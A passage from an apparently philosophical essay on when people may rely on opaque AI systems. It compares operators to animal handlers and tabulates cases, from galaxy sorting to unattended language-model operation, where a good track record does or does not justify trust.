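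They also compare an operator who knows her system well with an animal handler, who can tell from small signs what an animal is about to do without knowing how its brain works. The comparison resembles Vacura's dog example but is more favorable. Handlers do learn this, and an experienced radiologist might likewise learn which kinds of scan a network tends to get wrong.

It is doubtful that the proposal is enough on its own. Handlers get to know their dogs by working with them every day, but a commander who follows the default will seldom use the system, and then only when she is overloaded. Exhausted people also tend to misjudge how exhausted they are. Wood and Rebera mention that fatigue and the tendency to trust machines too much can distort such decisions, and they would have superiors take the choice away from people who can't make it well. They present judgment as an addition to technical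 and institutional safeguards, not a substitute. This seems right, since the commander can't sensibly limit a system to incoming missiles unless somebody has tested how well it recognizes them.

### When a good record is enough

Reliance does not always require understanding. Anesthesiologists are justified in using gases even though nobody can fully explain how they work, and astronomers are justified in letting a neural network sort pictures of galaxies. Duede points out that opacity makes no difference to whether people should believe outputs they can check independently.

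For other uses, a record of success isn't enough, for the different reasons in this table.

| Use | Is a good record enough? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting pictures of galaxies | Yes | Astronomers can check a sample, and mistakes do little harm |
| Suggesting molecules for new drugs | Yes | Chemists test each molecule before anyone takes it |
| Looking for tumors on the scanner used in the tests | Usually, if the tests were large | The cases are alike, but the hospital must keep checking for ones the network misses |
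| Looking for tumors on a new scanner | No | The old tests may not apply |
| Deciding on its own who gets a loan | No | The applicant is entitled to a reason |
| Running an important computer system unattended with a language model | Not at present | Nobody can sample the tasks properly, and one rare failure could be very costly |

The last three cases do not all require an understanding of the whole network. The hospital can solve its problem by repeating the tests on the new scanner. If a readable rule predicts repayment about as well, the bank can use it and give the rule as its reason. Only the language model's users have no obvious way around the problem. They can restrict what it can do, keep a person in charge and watch for failures, but to rely on it in situations unlike any they have tested, they would need to know more about why it behaves as it does.
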